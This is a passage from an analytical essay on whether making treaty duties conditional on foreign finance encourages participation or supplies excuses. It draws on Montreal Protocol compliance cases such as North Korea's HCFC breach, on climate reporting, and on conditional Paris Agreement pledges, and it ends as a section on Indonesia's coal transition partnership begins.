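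Testing the excuse claim would require following countries after they joined. If the claim is right, countries under a finance condition should act later than countries under a firm duty, even when both could have acted cheaply and had received similar sums. *Regime design and cooperation* (Castro 2014) used the International Regimes Database to test whether treating countries differently improves participation and compliance, and that database might supply some of the data.

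The main obstacle to measuring how funding affects ratification is the small number of treaties that make duties depend on finance. The ozone, climate, biodiversity and Stockholm treaties do, and a search might add a few more. Four treaties and 154 countries yield hundreds of ratification decisions, but every government is responding to the same four texts, so any other trait those treaties share could produce the same pattern.

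Researchers could avoid this problem by showing treaty officials or legislators invented treaties in which the size of the fund, the donors' payment record and the finance condition vary at random, and asking which ones they would recommend joining. Because the terms would be random, negotiators' guesses about which countries would join could not distort the comparison. But recommending a treaty in a survey is easier than carrying it out, for example by closing factories, so the experiment would show more about what makes officials willing to sign than about what they would do afterwards.

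## Compliance records under the Montreal Protocol

Ratification statistics cannot separate the effect of a finance condition from the effect of the money itself. Compliance records come closer, because the condition matters most when a limit takes effect and a government says it received too little funding to meet it. Under the Montreal Protocol, such a government can send a letter under Article 5(6) and ask the other parties for relief.

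### The funding dispute of 1994 to 1996

India and China both complained about funding within five years of joining. When India threatened to leave in October 1994, the Multilateral Fund had paid out only $25 million of the $216 million it had received, according to Duval. Officials blamed the low payout on slow project approvals and late contributions, while recipients suspected that donors were losing interest.

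Donors were $177 million behind on the $393 million they had pledged, but the Fund was also holding $191 million that it had not yet spent. Prompt payment by every donor would mostly have added to that unspent balance. Some delay in spending was normal because the Fund pays for projects over several years. Recipients shared responsibility for the delay, since they held half the seats on the committee that approved projects. By 1996 donors had largely caught up, having paid about 88% of their contributions for 1991 to 1995.

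In 1996, China's environment agency said it was working out a strategy to eliminate ozone-depleting chemicals gradually, but that China could not meet its commitments without more money and technology. It estimated that replacing CFCs in refrigerator factories alone would cost $260 million, almost half of the $540 million that the Fund had for all developing countries in 1997 to 1999. Meanwhile, state planners were aiming for a 30% increase in refrigerators that used CFCs.

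The planners may simply have expected more Chinese families to buy refrigerators, but the increase also had a strategic advantage. Duval explains that the treaty based each developing country's CFC limits on its average consumption in 1995 to 1997, unless the cap of 0.3 kilograms per head was lower. The more CFCs China used in those years, the higher its later limits would be and the more it could ask donors to pay for. In Harstad's model of the forest owner, a recipient has the same incentive to make its polluting alternative look profitable.

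India and China had not broken any limit, because the ten-year delay gave developing countries no CFC ceiling to meet until 1999. They were bargaining over future compliance. Other developing countries did the same at the annual meetings of 1995, 1996 and 1997, when their representatives said that phase-out efforts would depend on donors paying what they owed. These statements put pressure on donors without any government having to claim that it had done everything it could.

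China and India both stayed in the treaty and signed the closure agreements of 1999. China had shut nearly all its plants by July 2007, and India, by its government's account, ended CFC production in August 2008, except for use in inhalers. The main closures came well before the 2010 deadline, which counts against the idea that the governments were using the funding dispute to avoid acting at all. But the donors were paying by then, and the Fund released each instalment only after checking the cuts, so the dispute doesn't show whether either country would have closed its factories if the money had stopped.

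### Money as a penalty

The Fund could also withhold money to make recipients comply. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, studied the Implementation Committee's work up to December 1995. Most of its early cases concerned countries that had failed to report how much they produced and consumed. The Committee invited 16 persistent offenders to explain themselves. Four did not co-operate, but half of those it questioned brought some data or sent it shortly before the meeting.

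The Committee also helped make Fund money conditional on a country reporting its baseline, the past consumption used to calculate its later limits under the treaty. It threatened to remove a country's funding only once, in Mauritania's case, and the threat brought almost immediate results.

Article 5(5) does not cover data reporting, so Mauritania could not argue that its duty to report depended on finance. Reporting is also far cheaper than closing a factory. Victor found that the Committee directly influenced countries only where they could comply fairly easily. He thought the Fund's grants for collecting data had done more for reporting than the Committee had. The Mauritanian case is therefore good evidence that a performance condition can get a country to report its data, but weak evidence that it can force costly cuts.

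The first formal cases about the limits themselves came in 1995, when Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine told the Committee that they were about to miss their deadlines. These countries were moving from communism to market economies. They were not Article 5 parties, so their duties did not depend on finance and they could not draw on the Multilateral Fund. The Global Environment Facility, a separate fund, agreed to finance costly projects in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine on condition that the Committee approved each country's plan for returning to compliance.

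Those three governments got time and money even though no clause made their duties depend on finance. The case suggests that the other parties will help a country in trouble, whatever its treaty rights, because they want its emissions to fall. Article 5(5) may give a developing country a stronger claim to such help, but a country can get help without it.

### Chinese CFC-11 after the payments

After 2010, emissions of CFC-11, a gas once common in refrigeration and foam-making, should have fallen slowly, because the only large sources left should have been old foam and equipment. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that annual world emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, after 2012. The following year another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace between 40% and 60% of the rise to eastern China, where foam makers had gone back to CFC-11,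 reportedly because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Emissions fell sharply once the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers.

Lack of finance could not have excused this breach, because the Fund had paid to end CFC production and inspectors had checked the closures. But the closure agreement covered known plants, and the new producers were operating secretly. The grant also paid for closure only once, while foam makers who chose a legal substitute paid a higher price with every purchase. The Fund had less leverage too, because its ten years of CFC payments had ended. It was still financing China's HCFC phase-out, but that money depended on cuts in a different group of chemicals.

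In July 2019 the parties' working group discussed the emissions and kept them on the agenda for that year's Meeting of the Parties, according to IISD, a Canadian institute that reports on UN negotiations. The group also discussed and closed an item on North Korea's warning that it might miss its HCFC targets. Both countries had compliance problems, although China had received payments and North Korea said it had not.

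### How often developing countries miss their limits

Most developing countries are well inside their HCFC limits. By the latest figures, their total consumption had fallen to 35.9% of the baseline. The ceiling was 65% until the end of 2024 and 32.5% from 2025. The *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026), which covers the Committee's July meeting, attributes the 35.9% figure to the Fund's staff, who expect these countries to meet the new ceiling. The report comes from the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty.

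Some failures are not visible in the total. The Committee's papers for that meeting name sixteen parties whose 2024 data had appeared to exceed a limit. Two, Israel and Tajikistan, follow the timetable for developed countries. The other fourteen are Article 5 parties, about a tenth of all developing countries in the treaty.

| Position in July 2026 | Article 5 parties |
|---|---|
| Had sent corrected data | Eritrea, Mozambique, Namibia, Sri Lanka, Uganda, Zambia |
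| Complied once the parties had accepted a new baseline | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Morocco |
| Still owed an explanation for 2024, but complied in 2025 | Guinea |
| Had its case deferred because the pandemic had distorted baselines | Saint Lucia |
| Complied in 2025 and promised lasting compliance by 2027 | Saint Vincent and the Grenadines |
| Asked for a higher baseline | Mali |
| Had not replied | Cabo Verde |
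| Blamed missing aid | North Korea |

Eight of the fourteen cases ended with a correction of the figures. Zambia, for example, first blamed a typing error, then found that it had counted refrigerant mixtures and their ingredients separately. Its corrected figures were within the limit, and the Committee took no further action.

Nearly all the remaining cases involve the 2024 HFC freeze. Article 5(5) covers HFC limits, so a government that had waited for money could have invoked it. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, which exceeded its limit by 82%, instead cited a volcanic eruption, the pandemic and a building boom that increased demand for air conditioning. It also mentioned the high cost of new technology for a small island, but did not claim that donors had failed it.

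Saint Vincent first proposed to return to compliance in 2034, under a plan that ran to 2035. Committee members said this was too long, and one suggested 2029. The government had already restricted imports to about 68% below their 2024 level, and it complied in 2025, before most of the money had arrived and before it had submitted a full HFC plan to the Fund for approval. The sudden cut left too little gas for repairs, so the government raised its 2026 quota and committed to comply by 2027.

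Mali reported consumption 4.4 times its permitted level. It said its baseline was too low because its import licensing system had not been fully working from 2020 to 2022 and it had estimated its consumption without a survey. It blamed the missing survey on "financial constraints", as Guinea had. Mali thus gave lack of money as a reason for poor data, but Article 5(5) does not cover reporting. Mali asked to raise its baseline by 273.5%. Even with that increase, its 2024 consumption would have been about 19% above the permitted level. The Committee asked for more evidence, which Mali says is hard to find because of its long security crisis.

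A higher baseline is more valuable than temporary relief because it raises a country's limit in every later year. The Fund's Executive Committee also uses baselines to assess how much money a country should get. Governments therefore have an incentive to exaggerate their baselines, and the Implementation Committee demands invoices, customs papers or surveys before it will approve a change. Armenia asked for a 56% increase and failed to satisfy the Committee at four meetings. Its case awaits an independent check due in 2027. But some countries have asked for lower baselines, including Belize, which requested a 67% cut.

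Compliance cases can last about a decade, as Libya's did. The parties found Libya in breach of its HCFC limits in 2015, and the Implementation Committee then monitored its promises to ban imports and purchases of HCFC air conditioners. Libya's laws allowed a purchasing ban only for public bodies, which the Committee accepted after some debate. In July 2025 the Committee congratulated Libya on its return to compliance. These details come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025).

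### North Korea's plea

North Korea is the clearest case of a government blaming missing finance for a breach. It joined the treaty in 1995 and had difficulty reducing HCFCs after projects to supply substitutes stopped in 2014. In July 2025, its representative told the Committee that his government had notified the Secretariat in April 2019 that it could no longer meet its HCFC target. The government raised the issue with the other parties at two meetings in 2019, and wrote again in May 2020 that the suspension of aid made the 35% cut due that year unlikely.

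The grant record supports part of North Korea's account. The Fund had approved $22.9 million for the country by late 2014, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVI/15*. Approvals grew by less than half a million dollars over the next eleven years, reaching $23.4 million at the end of 2025, according to the Secretariat's country page. The UN agencies that had run North Korea's projects said the Security Council's sanctions had made their work impossible.

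In 2020 the parties found North Korea in breach for 2019 and accepted its plan to end HCFC production and cut consumption to 33.2 tonnes (weighted by damage to the ozone layer) by 2023. The government had said that the plan depended on aid from the Fund. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXII/6* was lenient but did not remove the limits. North Korea would still be treated as a party in good standing as long as it worked towards them, and would remain eligible for appropriate assistance.

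The aid did not come, and in 2023 North Korea reported producing 24.8 tonnes of HCFCs and consuming 57.8 tonnes. The 2024 figures were lower, at 21.6 and 51.4 tonnes, but still above the treaty's limits of 17.9 and 50.7. In November 2025, after several cautions, the parties suspended trade in HCFCs with North Korea until it returned to compliance (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXXVII/12*). This was the first time they had suspended treaty rights, the most severe category of response on their list.

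North Korea called the suspension wholly unacceptable. In July 2026 it repeated that it could not comply because sanctions had cut off the help an Article 5 party was entitled to. The Secretariat's representative replied that the Secretariat had no power to lift sanctions, and told the Committee that the situation had no precedent. The Committee asked for a study of the sanctions' effects and suggested an online workshop. If the Secretariat could not establish reliable contact within sixty days, it was to look for a go-between.

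North Korea's plea had some merit, since the Fund had stopped helping it. In an Article 5(6) letter, it could have argued that a fund that cannot operate in a country has failed that country, whatever the cause. But the Security Council had imposed the sanctions in response to North Korea's weapons programmes, and the donors had not refused to pay. If a government could use the consequences of its own conduct as an excuse, it could renew that excuse whenever it chose.

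North Korea was also able to make some cuts without aid. Its consumption fell by 11% and its production by 13% between 2021 and 2024, although the projects had stopped. By July 2026 it had not reported data for 2025, when its consumption limit fell to about 25 tonnes, half the amount it had used in 2024. The lack of aid may matter more for this deeper cut than it did for the small amount by which the country exceeded its limit in 2024.

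The treaty counts consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so North Korea must have imported about 30 tonnes of HCFCs in 2024, unless its data are wrong. Yet no other party had reported exporting HCFCs to it after 2021. The trade suspension can cut off these supplies only if other governments find out where they come from.

### Whether anyone has sent the Article 5(6) letter

In 2019 and 2020, North Korea told the Ozone Secretariat that it expected to miss its limits and attributed this to missing assistance. These messages met much of what Article 5(6) requires. The Secretariat's list of papers for the July 2019 working group includes North Korea's submission on the risk, so the other parties knew of it before the annual meeting. But the Committee's later accounts of the messages do not cite Article 5(6), and the parties responded through the ordinary non-compliance procedure.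 A notification under Article 5(6) would have suspended that procedure until the parties' next meeting.

A search for a formal notice covered these sources:

- the Implementation Committee's discussions of countries over their limits, in its reports of July 2025, November 2025 and July 2026;
- the parties' 2025 decision on North Korea, which recites the earlier history;
- Duval's article of 1999;
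- the executive summary of Victor's study of the years to 1995.

None of them mentions a country that used Article 5(6). Even Duval, who recommended the letter, gave no example of its use.

The search leaves a gap between Duval's article and 2025, which the Committee's annual reports for those years and the Secretariat's correspondence might fill. A Secretariat review of all the cases the Committee considered from July 2015 to October 2024 provides some indirect evidence for the second half of that gap. Members discussed the review in November 2025 and raised late reports, weak customs controls, online sales and confusion over mixtures of gases, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025). The reported discussion includes no complaint that inadequate finance had caused breaches. If several governments had used the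 clause in that decade, members would probably have mentioned it.

Formal use of Article 5(6) therefore seems to have been rare at most, and there may have been none.

### Why governments have had little use for the clause

The simplest explanation is that few countries have been in breach, so few have needed an excuse. The Fund's approved plans cover 87% of the HCFC total from which it measures cuts, and every Article 5 party has a project for the refrigeration repair trade. Since the Fund releases money only as countries meet their limits, a government with a project gains more by complying than by claiming it lacks the money to comply. This explanation fits HCFCs better than HFCs, because some countries still lack a full HFC plan.

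Cheap substitutes also help countries comply. Libya reported in 2025 that alternatives to HCFC air conditioners cost less and dominated its market. HCFC-22 models made up 0.4% of the units imported through the port of Misurata in 2024. The Libyan government wanted to close its case, so it had reason to present the market favourably, but the pattern is plausible. When a substitute is cheaper, a country doesn't need much money to switch, so a finance condition makes little difference. For China's illegal foam makers, the banned chemical was cheaper than the substitutes, and they returned to it. The Fund's payments and falling prices probably reinforced each other, and the compliance figures cannot show how much each contributed.

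The ban on trade with non-parties probably explains why India did not carry out its threat to leave. But a government that sends the Article 5(6) letter remains a party and keeps its trading rights, so the ban does not explain why India or any other country did not send one.

The Secretariat sends the letter to every party, and this publicity might deter governments from writing one, although they already admit their failures in public reports. Saint Vincent explained its excess to a committee of foreign officials, and Israel reported that wartime imports for its defence and health sectors had put it in breach. The letter is more awkward because it also accuses donors, some of whom will decide the country's next grant. That gives governments a reason to avoid the letter, but it would not have stopped North Korea, which had little aid left to lose and was already accusing donors of double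 standards.

A better explanation is that the letter offers very little, because the proceedings it delays are usually mild. A country that cannot comply can submit a plan of action, keep its access to the Fund and take several years to recover. North Korea missed its limit in 2019, and the parties did not penalise it until 2025. A country that believes its limit is wrong can ask for a lasting change to its baseline. Victor noted that governments unsure of their own ability to comply had been reluctant to create a harsher procedure. Keeping the procedure mild also made the letter's protection less valuable.

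The Fund's Executive Committee is also a better place for governments to complain about money, because it can increase a grant. During funding talks in 2025, some Article 5 parties told the committee about technical and financial problems with HFC plans it had already approved, without saying that they would miss a limit.

Donors may still have paid more reliably to avoid such letters. The recovery in payments after 1994 is consistent with that, but it followed India's threat to leave, and donors may have been responding to the threat or merely paying late. Showing that the clause itself influenced them would require the papers in which donor governments decided how much to pay.

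The clause will face a harder test under the Fund's budget for 2027 to 2029. That budget covers the first real cut in HFCs for most developing countries, 10% by 2029, and is the last full one before they must end nearly all their HCFC use in 2030. Governments were due to settle it at their 2026 meeting. Saint Vincent plans to submit its HFC plan to the Executive Committee in December 2026, so its money will come largely from the new budget. If donors agree to much less than the $1.2 billion at which the estimates started, countries without an approved plan will have the strongest case yet for sending the letter. They will also know that North Korea blamed missing aid and still faced the trade suspension.

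## Counts of reports and pledges under the climate treaties

North Korea's case under the Montreal Protocol has no parallel in the climate treaties, because the climate convention set no emission limits that a developing country could miss. The convention did require reports, and since 2015 the Paris Agreement has required pledges. Counts of these reports and pledges show who took part and how much governments made conditional on money, but they are weaker evidence of what any government did at home.

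### First reports and the arrival of money

Article 12(5) of the climate convention gave each developing country three years to submit its first national report, which contained an inventory of its emissions and an account of its climate policies. The three years ran either from the date the convention took effect for that country or from the date when funds became available. Developed countries had six months, and the least developed countries could report whenever they chose.

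The convention took effect in March 1994. If the deadline had not also depended on funding, the founding members would have owed their reports by March 1997. Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay submitted theirs later that year. India reported in June 2004, and China and Brazil in December 2004, all more than seven years after that date.

Late funding explains some of this delay. The Global Environment Facility pays for these reports, including China's. China began work in 2001 and finished a little over three years later, so most of its delay came before the project started. But Brazil had its grant by 1996 and took another eight years, so it was not waiting for a first payment. It may have taken so long partly because it had to measure emissions from forest clearance and cattle that few countries had studied.

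The clause also let governments influence their own deadlines. A country had to apply for its grant, and the convention set no date for applying, so a slow application postponed the report. The convention also did not define when funds were "available", which could mean when donors paid the Facility, when the Facility approved a grant or when the money reached the ministry. In 2005 governments settled this for later reports by making them due within four years of the first payment, with a possible one-year extension.

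This record gives some support to the claim that the finance condition gave countries an excuse for delay. Writing a report costs little, and donors had promised to cover the agreed full cost, yet large countries with capable civil services took a decade to report. But a country that had never compiled an emissions inventory would have been slow under any rule. Developed countries reported sooner partly because they already had the energy and farm statistics.

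Reporting has since become more regular. The Paris Agreement requires a transparency report every two years, and the first was due at the end of 2024. By late October 2026, 137 parties had submitted one, covering about 85% of global emissions, according to WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026). Developing countries receive support for these reports too, but the deadline no longer depends on it. The poorest countries and small islands may still report at their discretion. The firmer deadline may have helped, and so may twenty years of grants that trained the people who now write the reports, but the counts don't show how much each contributed.

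### Mitigation actions that asked for support

Governments next tried making individual projects depend on money. At the Bali climate conference in December 2007, they invited developing countries to take "nationally appropriate mitigation actions", supported by technology, finance and training from abroad. A government might propose a bus network or a programme to insulate houses, state what it needed and wait for a donor. The convention's secretariat later opened a registry where governments could list actions that needed support and donors could list what they offered.

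Requests in the registry far outnumbered the matches it recorded. Competition for money was just as stiff outside the registry. In 2012 Germany and Britain set up the NAMA Facility to fund these actions, and it chose about one in ten of the 47 proposals submitted to its first call.

Some of the other proposals were probably weak, and a low success rate is normal when a small fund invites applications from the whole developing world. Nobody systematically followed the unfunded proposals, so it is unclear how many governments went ahead anyway. Testing the excuse claim would require that number.

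Governments are often urged to describe and price their conditional targets better, which would make it easier for a willing donor to pay but wouldn't make donors willing. Proposals to the NAMA Facility had to include a description and a budget, and most still went unfunded. In Harstad's model of the forest owner, the buyer knows the price exactly and still delays.

### What the first plans were conditional on

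The Paris Agreement moved the condition from single projects to whole national plans. In *Conditional nationally determined contributions in the Paris Agreement*, Pauw, Castro and colleagues (2020) examined the 168 national plans (NDCs) that governments had submitted by June 2019 and counted 136 of them (81%) as conditional. The total counts the European Union's shared plan once and includes the plans of rich countries, which rarely ask for help. The Devpolicy article by Pickering and the same three colleagues is based on this study.

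The conditions concerned finance, technology and capacity-building (training and institutions), and governments attached them to measures for adapting to climate change as well as to emission cuts. UNFCCC's *2023 NDC Synthesis Report* (2023) found that carrying out the conditional parts of the plans depended mostly on this kind of support, but also on access to carbon markets and the amount of carbon that forests can absorb. Donors cannot satisfy a condition about how much carbon forests absorb, so a government that relies on one could miss its conditional target even with full funding.

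A condition that a donor could act on would name a sum, the form of the help, a date, and someone to judge whether the help had arrived. Without those details, the text of a plan can support both donor and recipient in a dispute. Suppose a government says that it will double its wind power "with adequate international support" and receives a loan for half the cost. The government can say that the condition has failed because half is not adequate, and the lender can say that it has paid its part and the government should build half of the turbines.

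The team's argument about these conditions centers on a conflict between equity and feasibility. On equity, the team argues that many of these countries are poor and have added little to global emissions. A conditional target lets such a country put on record what it would do if richer countries paid, without taking on the cost of a problem it did little to cause. If the targets then bring in more money, they are a "foothold for equity".

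The same targets make the plans less likely to succeed. If most developing countries will deliver their full plans only with help, the outcome of the agreement depends on other governments' budgets. The researchers call this a possible "Achilles heel". In Devpolicy they singled out the United States, which by 2019 had scaled down its climate finance and was planning to leave the agreement. The United States did leave, rejoined in 2021, and left again in January 2026.

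The equity argument depends on conditional targets attracting money, and the evidence for that is thin. The same team found that donors were already giving climate aid to many countries that had set no conditions. The feasibility argument is better supported, because it requires only that total requests exceeded what donors had promised. Each new request also competes for the same limited money. Vague conditions weaken the equity argument too, because donors cannot easily tell which payment would cut the most emissions or help the poorest country.

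In Climate Policy, the researchers argued that clearer arrangements for support would reassure developing countries that they could set more ambitious targets and still meet them. On this view, the condition reflects a lack of trust, as it does for the reluctant country in the worked example. If that is right, reliable finance should lead governments to move measures from the conditional part of their plans to the unconditional part. The third round of plans is the first chance to look for this shift since donors met their original $100 billion promise.

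### The third round of plans

Governments were due to submit new plans, with targets for 2035, by February 2025. Most were late, including many rich ones. UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) reviews the 64 plans the secretariat had received by the end of September 2025. Submissions rose sharply before the November climate conference in Brazil, and 128 parties had submitted plans by the end of the year, according to UNDP, the UN's development agency. More than 50 parties postponed theirs into 2026, which UNDP attributes to political and operational reasons.

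The number kept rising in 2026. A draft decision from that year's conference in Turkey, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), commended the 167 parties that had communicated new plans by 18 November. IEA's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* (2026) reports that 194 parties had submitted plans in earlier rounds, so about 86% of them had submitted new ones, some 21 months late.

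Of the 64 governments in the 2025 review, 89% set targets for the whole economy, up from 81% in their previous plans. This is better evidence of participation than the number of plans submitted, because a target for the whole economy leaves fewer places for emissions to grow unnoticed. But these governments submitted early and may be keener than the rest.

About two-thirds of the 64 plans had conditional elements, compared with 81% in 2019. The 64 are a different group of countries, in which rich countries may be overrepresented, so the lower share is not evidence that governments were dropping their conditions. Testing for that would require following the same countries from one plan to the next and checking whether the conditions on each measure had changed.

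The loss of one large member had more effect on the totals than any likely change in the conditions. In 2025 the UN estimated that the world's pledges would cut emissions by 10% by 2035. In 2026 it estimated 6%, as AFP reports in The Straits Times' *World’s climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what’s needed* (2026). By then the secretariat had received actual plans from many countries whose pledges it had previously modelled, and it had excluded the United States. The American target did not depend on outside finance, and it ended when the government reversed its position.

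### What the conditions are worth in emissions

Two UN bodies estimate how much depends on the conditional targets. The climate secretariat adds up the plans that governments have sent it, and UNEP's annual Emissions Gap Report compares the plans with what the temperature goals would require. Both calculate world emissions with and without the assumption that every conditional target is met. The table gives emissions in billions of tonnes (gigatonnes) of carbon dioxide equivalent a year.

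| Estimate | Without assuming full support | All conditional targets met | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 2035 of 64 parties (October 2025) | 13.0 | 12.3 | 0.7 |
| Emissions in 2035 of 113 parties (November 2025) | 32.1 | 31.4 | 0.7 |
| World emissions in 2035 compared with 2019 (October 2026) | 6% lower | 9% lower | 3 points |
| Shortfall in 2030 against a path to 2°C (November 2025) | 12 | About 10 | About 2 |
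| Warming this century (November 2025) | Up to 2.5°C | Up to 2.3°C | 0.2°C |

The figures in the first three rows are the secretariat's. The second row is taken from Mongabay India's *As global emissions start to drop, UN warns acceleration on climate action* (2025) and the third from Business Standard's *Current climate pledges will cut emissions by just 6% by 2035* (2026). The figures in the last two rows are UNEP's. The shortfall is taken from Mail & Guardian and the warming from UNEP (2025).

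The secretariat's figure of 13.0 billion tonnes probably understates how much depends on support. It is the middle of a range from 12.0 to 13.9, which seems to include some conditional targets already, because the range with all conditions met, 12.0 to 12.7, starts at the same point. The tops of the two ranges differ by 1.2 billion tonnes, which may be closer to the difference between full support and none.

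Between the first and second rows, 49 more parties submitted plans and the emissions covered more than doubled, yet the difference stayed at 0.7. The new submitters included China and the European Union, and neither made its target conditional on finance. Many countries set conditions, but together they produce a modest share of the world's emissions.

The 3 percentage points in the 2026 estimate are also uncertain. World emissions in 2019 were between 52 and 56 billion tonnes, depending on how one counts forests and farmland, so 3% would be about 1.6 billion tonnes. But rounding alone could put the true figure between 1 and 2 billion. Together, the estimates suggest that the conditional targets would cut emissions by 1 to 2 billion tonnes a year, or about 2% to 4% of current emissions.

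That is a small part of the cuts still needed. UNEP's 2026 report, whose summary appears in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), estimates that even if governments met every conditional target, emissions in 2035 would be 6 billion tonnes above a path that keeps warming below 2°C. They would be 16 billion tonnes above the path that returns warming to 1.5°C by 2100 with the smallest overshoot still possible. Without support, the first gap would be 7 or 8 billion tonnes.

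Finance conditions are therefore not the main reason the pledges are inadequate, since most of the shortfall lies in targets that governments have not set. The excuse claim could still be partly right about those missing targets, because a government that expects too little money may leave a measure out of its plan instead of listing it as conditional. Counts of conditional targets would miss such omissions.

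### The stated price and the money

Of the 64 governments in the secretariat's 2025 review, 88% gave some information on costs, and 52% (about 33) gave a figure for their total needs. Those figures added up to about $1.97 trillion. Governments said about $1.07 trillion should come from abroad and $214 billion from their own resources. They did not say where the other $682 billion, more than a third of the total, would come from.

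Developed countries first reached the promised $100 billion a year in 2022, two years late, when they provided or mobilised $115.9 billion, according to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. More than two-thirds of the public money that year was loans. At the 2024 climate conference in Baku, governments set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries in the lead. They also called for $1.3 trillion a year from all sources. The UN secretary-general said in November 2026 that this sum "must become real finance", according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026).

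The plans give totals for a period and the promises are yearly, so the two can't be compared directly. If the $1.07 trillion covers the ten years to 2035, it amounts to $107 billion a year. Some 33 countries would then need nearly as much each year as developed countries provided or mobilised for the whole developing world in 2022, or more than a third of the yearly sum promised for 2035. Many other developing countries have needs too, so the total would far exceed what donors now provide.

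The Straits Times also reports that global climate finance averaged $1.9 trillion a year in 2023 and 2024. That figure counts all climate spending in the world, including a German household's heat pump and a Chinese company's solar farm, so it does not show that the $1.97 trillion could be covered in about a year. Private investment accounted for most of the growth in climate finance. Emerging and developing countries other than China have nearly two-thirds of the world's people but receive less than a fifth of global clean energy investment.

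The stated price of $1.07 trillion also can't be taken as the cost of the conditional emission cuts. If support lowers the 64 countries' emissions by 1.2 billion tonnes in 2035, and the reduction grows evenly from zero in 2025, the cuts total 6 billion tonnes over ten years. At the stated price, that would be almost $180 a tonne, and protecting a forest or building a solar farm usually costs far less. The total must therefore include much besides the conditional cuts, most likely adaptation, since 73% of the plans have an adaptation component.

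Developed countries missed the $100 billion target in 2020 and 2021, so every developing country could truthfully complain about the shortfall, as it could about arrears in the Multilateral Fund. But the $100 billion was never divided into national shares, so no country could show how much of the shortfall was its own.

### Participation without a test of the condition

Under the Kyoto Protocol no developing country had an emissions target, and now most have one. This is the strongest point in favour of the participation claim. The ease of submitting a plan only partly weakens it, because a government that publishes a target risks criticism at home and abroad if it misses, and 194 parties accepted that risk.

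The conditions are harder to credit for the near-universal participation. Governments chose their own targets and could lawfully miss them, so nearly all would have joined even if no plan had contained a condition. Some developing countries, including China, also submitted plans without conditions. The option of a conditional target probably affected what countries wrote in their plans more than whether they submitted a plan.

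Letting governments make pledges conditional on finance may have made their plans more ambitious on paper. Without that option, a cautious government would have published only what it could do alone, and donors would not have known what more it was prepared to do. But another government might have promised the whole amount without aid. The total of 1 to 2 billion tonnes includes pledges of both kinds, and only the first kind is a gain from allowing conditions.

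The claim that conditions give governments an excuse has a different weakness. A vague condition does give a government a lasting excuse, but the government seldom needs one if it leaves only the conditional part of its plan undone, because it has broken no promise. The harm would come from failing to take measures that were possible without the finance, and a count of conditional plans can't identify those measures.

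The 2025 review contains two hints that governments held back. First, 80% of the 64 governments planned to use at least one of six low-cost ways of cutting emissions that have the greatest potential. They said support was most needed for three of the six, namely planting forests, solar power and reducing deforestation. Second, some governments had announced domestic projects that contribute to global efforts such as tripling renewable energy, and the secretariat expects these projects to exceed the targets in the plans by a significant margin. A government that builds more than it pledged either wrote a cautious plan or kept something in reserve. The secretariat did not say how many of these governments were developing countries, so the second hint is weaker.

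### Why a government might make most of its plan conditional

Low-cost measures can be expensive for a poor country because it has to borrow at higher rates. The UN secretary-general said at the 2026 conference that many developing countries pay two to three times more to borrow. Suppose a solar farm costs $100 million and lasts 25 years. A developer who borrows at 4% repays about $6.4 million a year, and one who borrows at 10% repays about $11 million. If a coal plant that delivers the same power costs $9 million a year, solar is cheaper than coal at the 4% rate but not at the 10% rate.

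The second government could honestly list solar power as conditional even though the technology is cheap. It needs a cheaper loan or a guarantee that lowers the interest rate, which would cost donors much less than paying for the solar farm. Few people who read "conditional on finance" in a national plan could tell that the cost of borrowing was the obstacle.

Real costs can also produce a very large conditional share. A country might be able to cut 10 million tonnes a year at a profit, another 10 million at $20 a tonne, and 15 million more at $60. If its government is poor and candid, it promises the first 10 million unaided and asks for $1.1 billion a year to pay for the other 25 million, which makes its plan 71% conditional. If it wants to bargain, it promises nothing unaided and asks for help with all 35 million. Both governments publish a large conditional target, and an outsider who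 does not know the costs cannot tell which one is bargaining.

The baseline makes the comparison harder still, because many developing countries promise cuts below the emissions they expect without new policies. If a country really expects to emit 100 million tonnes but publishes a forecast of 120 million, an unconditional promise to cut 20% commits it to 96 million, only 4 million below what it really expects. The Montreal Protocol reduces this problem by requiring invoices and customs papers for a past baseline, records that cannot exist for a forecast.

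Rich governments also bargain with conditional targets, so such targets are probably not just a habit of aid recipients. In 2010 the European Union promised to cut its emissions to 20% below the 1990 level by 2020, and to 30% below if other countries also acted. It never declared the condition met and kept 20% as its formal target. In 2019 its emissions were about 24% below the 1990 level, which beat the unconditional target. They passed the conditional target only in 2020, when the pandemic cut energy use and emissions were about 31% below the 1990 level.

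A similar comparison for developing countries would need data on each country's emissions and support over several years. The new transparency reports could eventually supply both, since developing countries are asked to include the support they have needed and received. A researcher could then look at countries that received little support. If they met their conditional targets anyway, the condition was probably a bargaining position. If they stopped near their unconditional targets while better-funded neighbours with similar costs went further, the money probably mattered. The first reports cover policies only up to 2022, which is too early for most of the projects that governments made conditional in their plans.

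## Four countries with conditional climate targets

Indonesia, South Africa, India and Pakistan all linked their climate plans to foreign support. Journalists and analysts have followed both the money and what the governments did, which allows a rough check of whether a government that blames missing money is making an excuse. It is making an excuse if it had received the money, or if it would have gained by acting without it. The transparency reports will eventually allow a more precise check.

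### Indonesia and the plant that stayed open

Indonesia raised its 2030 targets in 2022. Its unconditional target went from 29% to about 32% below expected emissions, and its target conditional on international support went from 41% to about 43%. The gap between the two stayed at 11 or 12 percentage points. Coal produces about 70% of the country's electricity, so it is the obvious place to look for the extra cuts.

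In November 2022 the United States, Japan and other rich countries agreed to help Indonesia move away from coal through a Just Energy Transition Partnership. In these partnerships, donors provide loans, grants and guarantees, and the recipient plans to replace coal power sooner than it would have alone. Unlike most conditional targets, a partnership names the donors and the sum. Donors hope their public money will reduce the risk for private banks, which will then lend much more. South Africa had agreed the first partnership in 2021, and Vietnam and Senegal later agreed their own.

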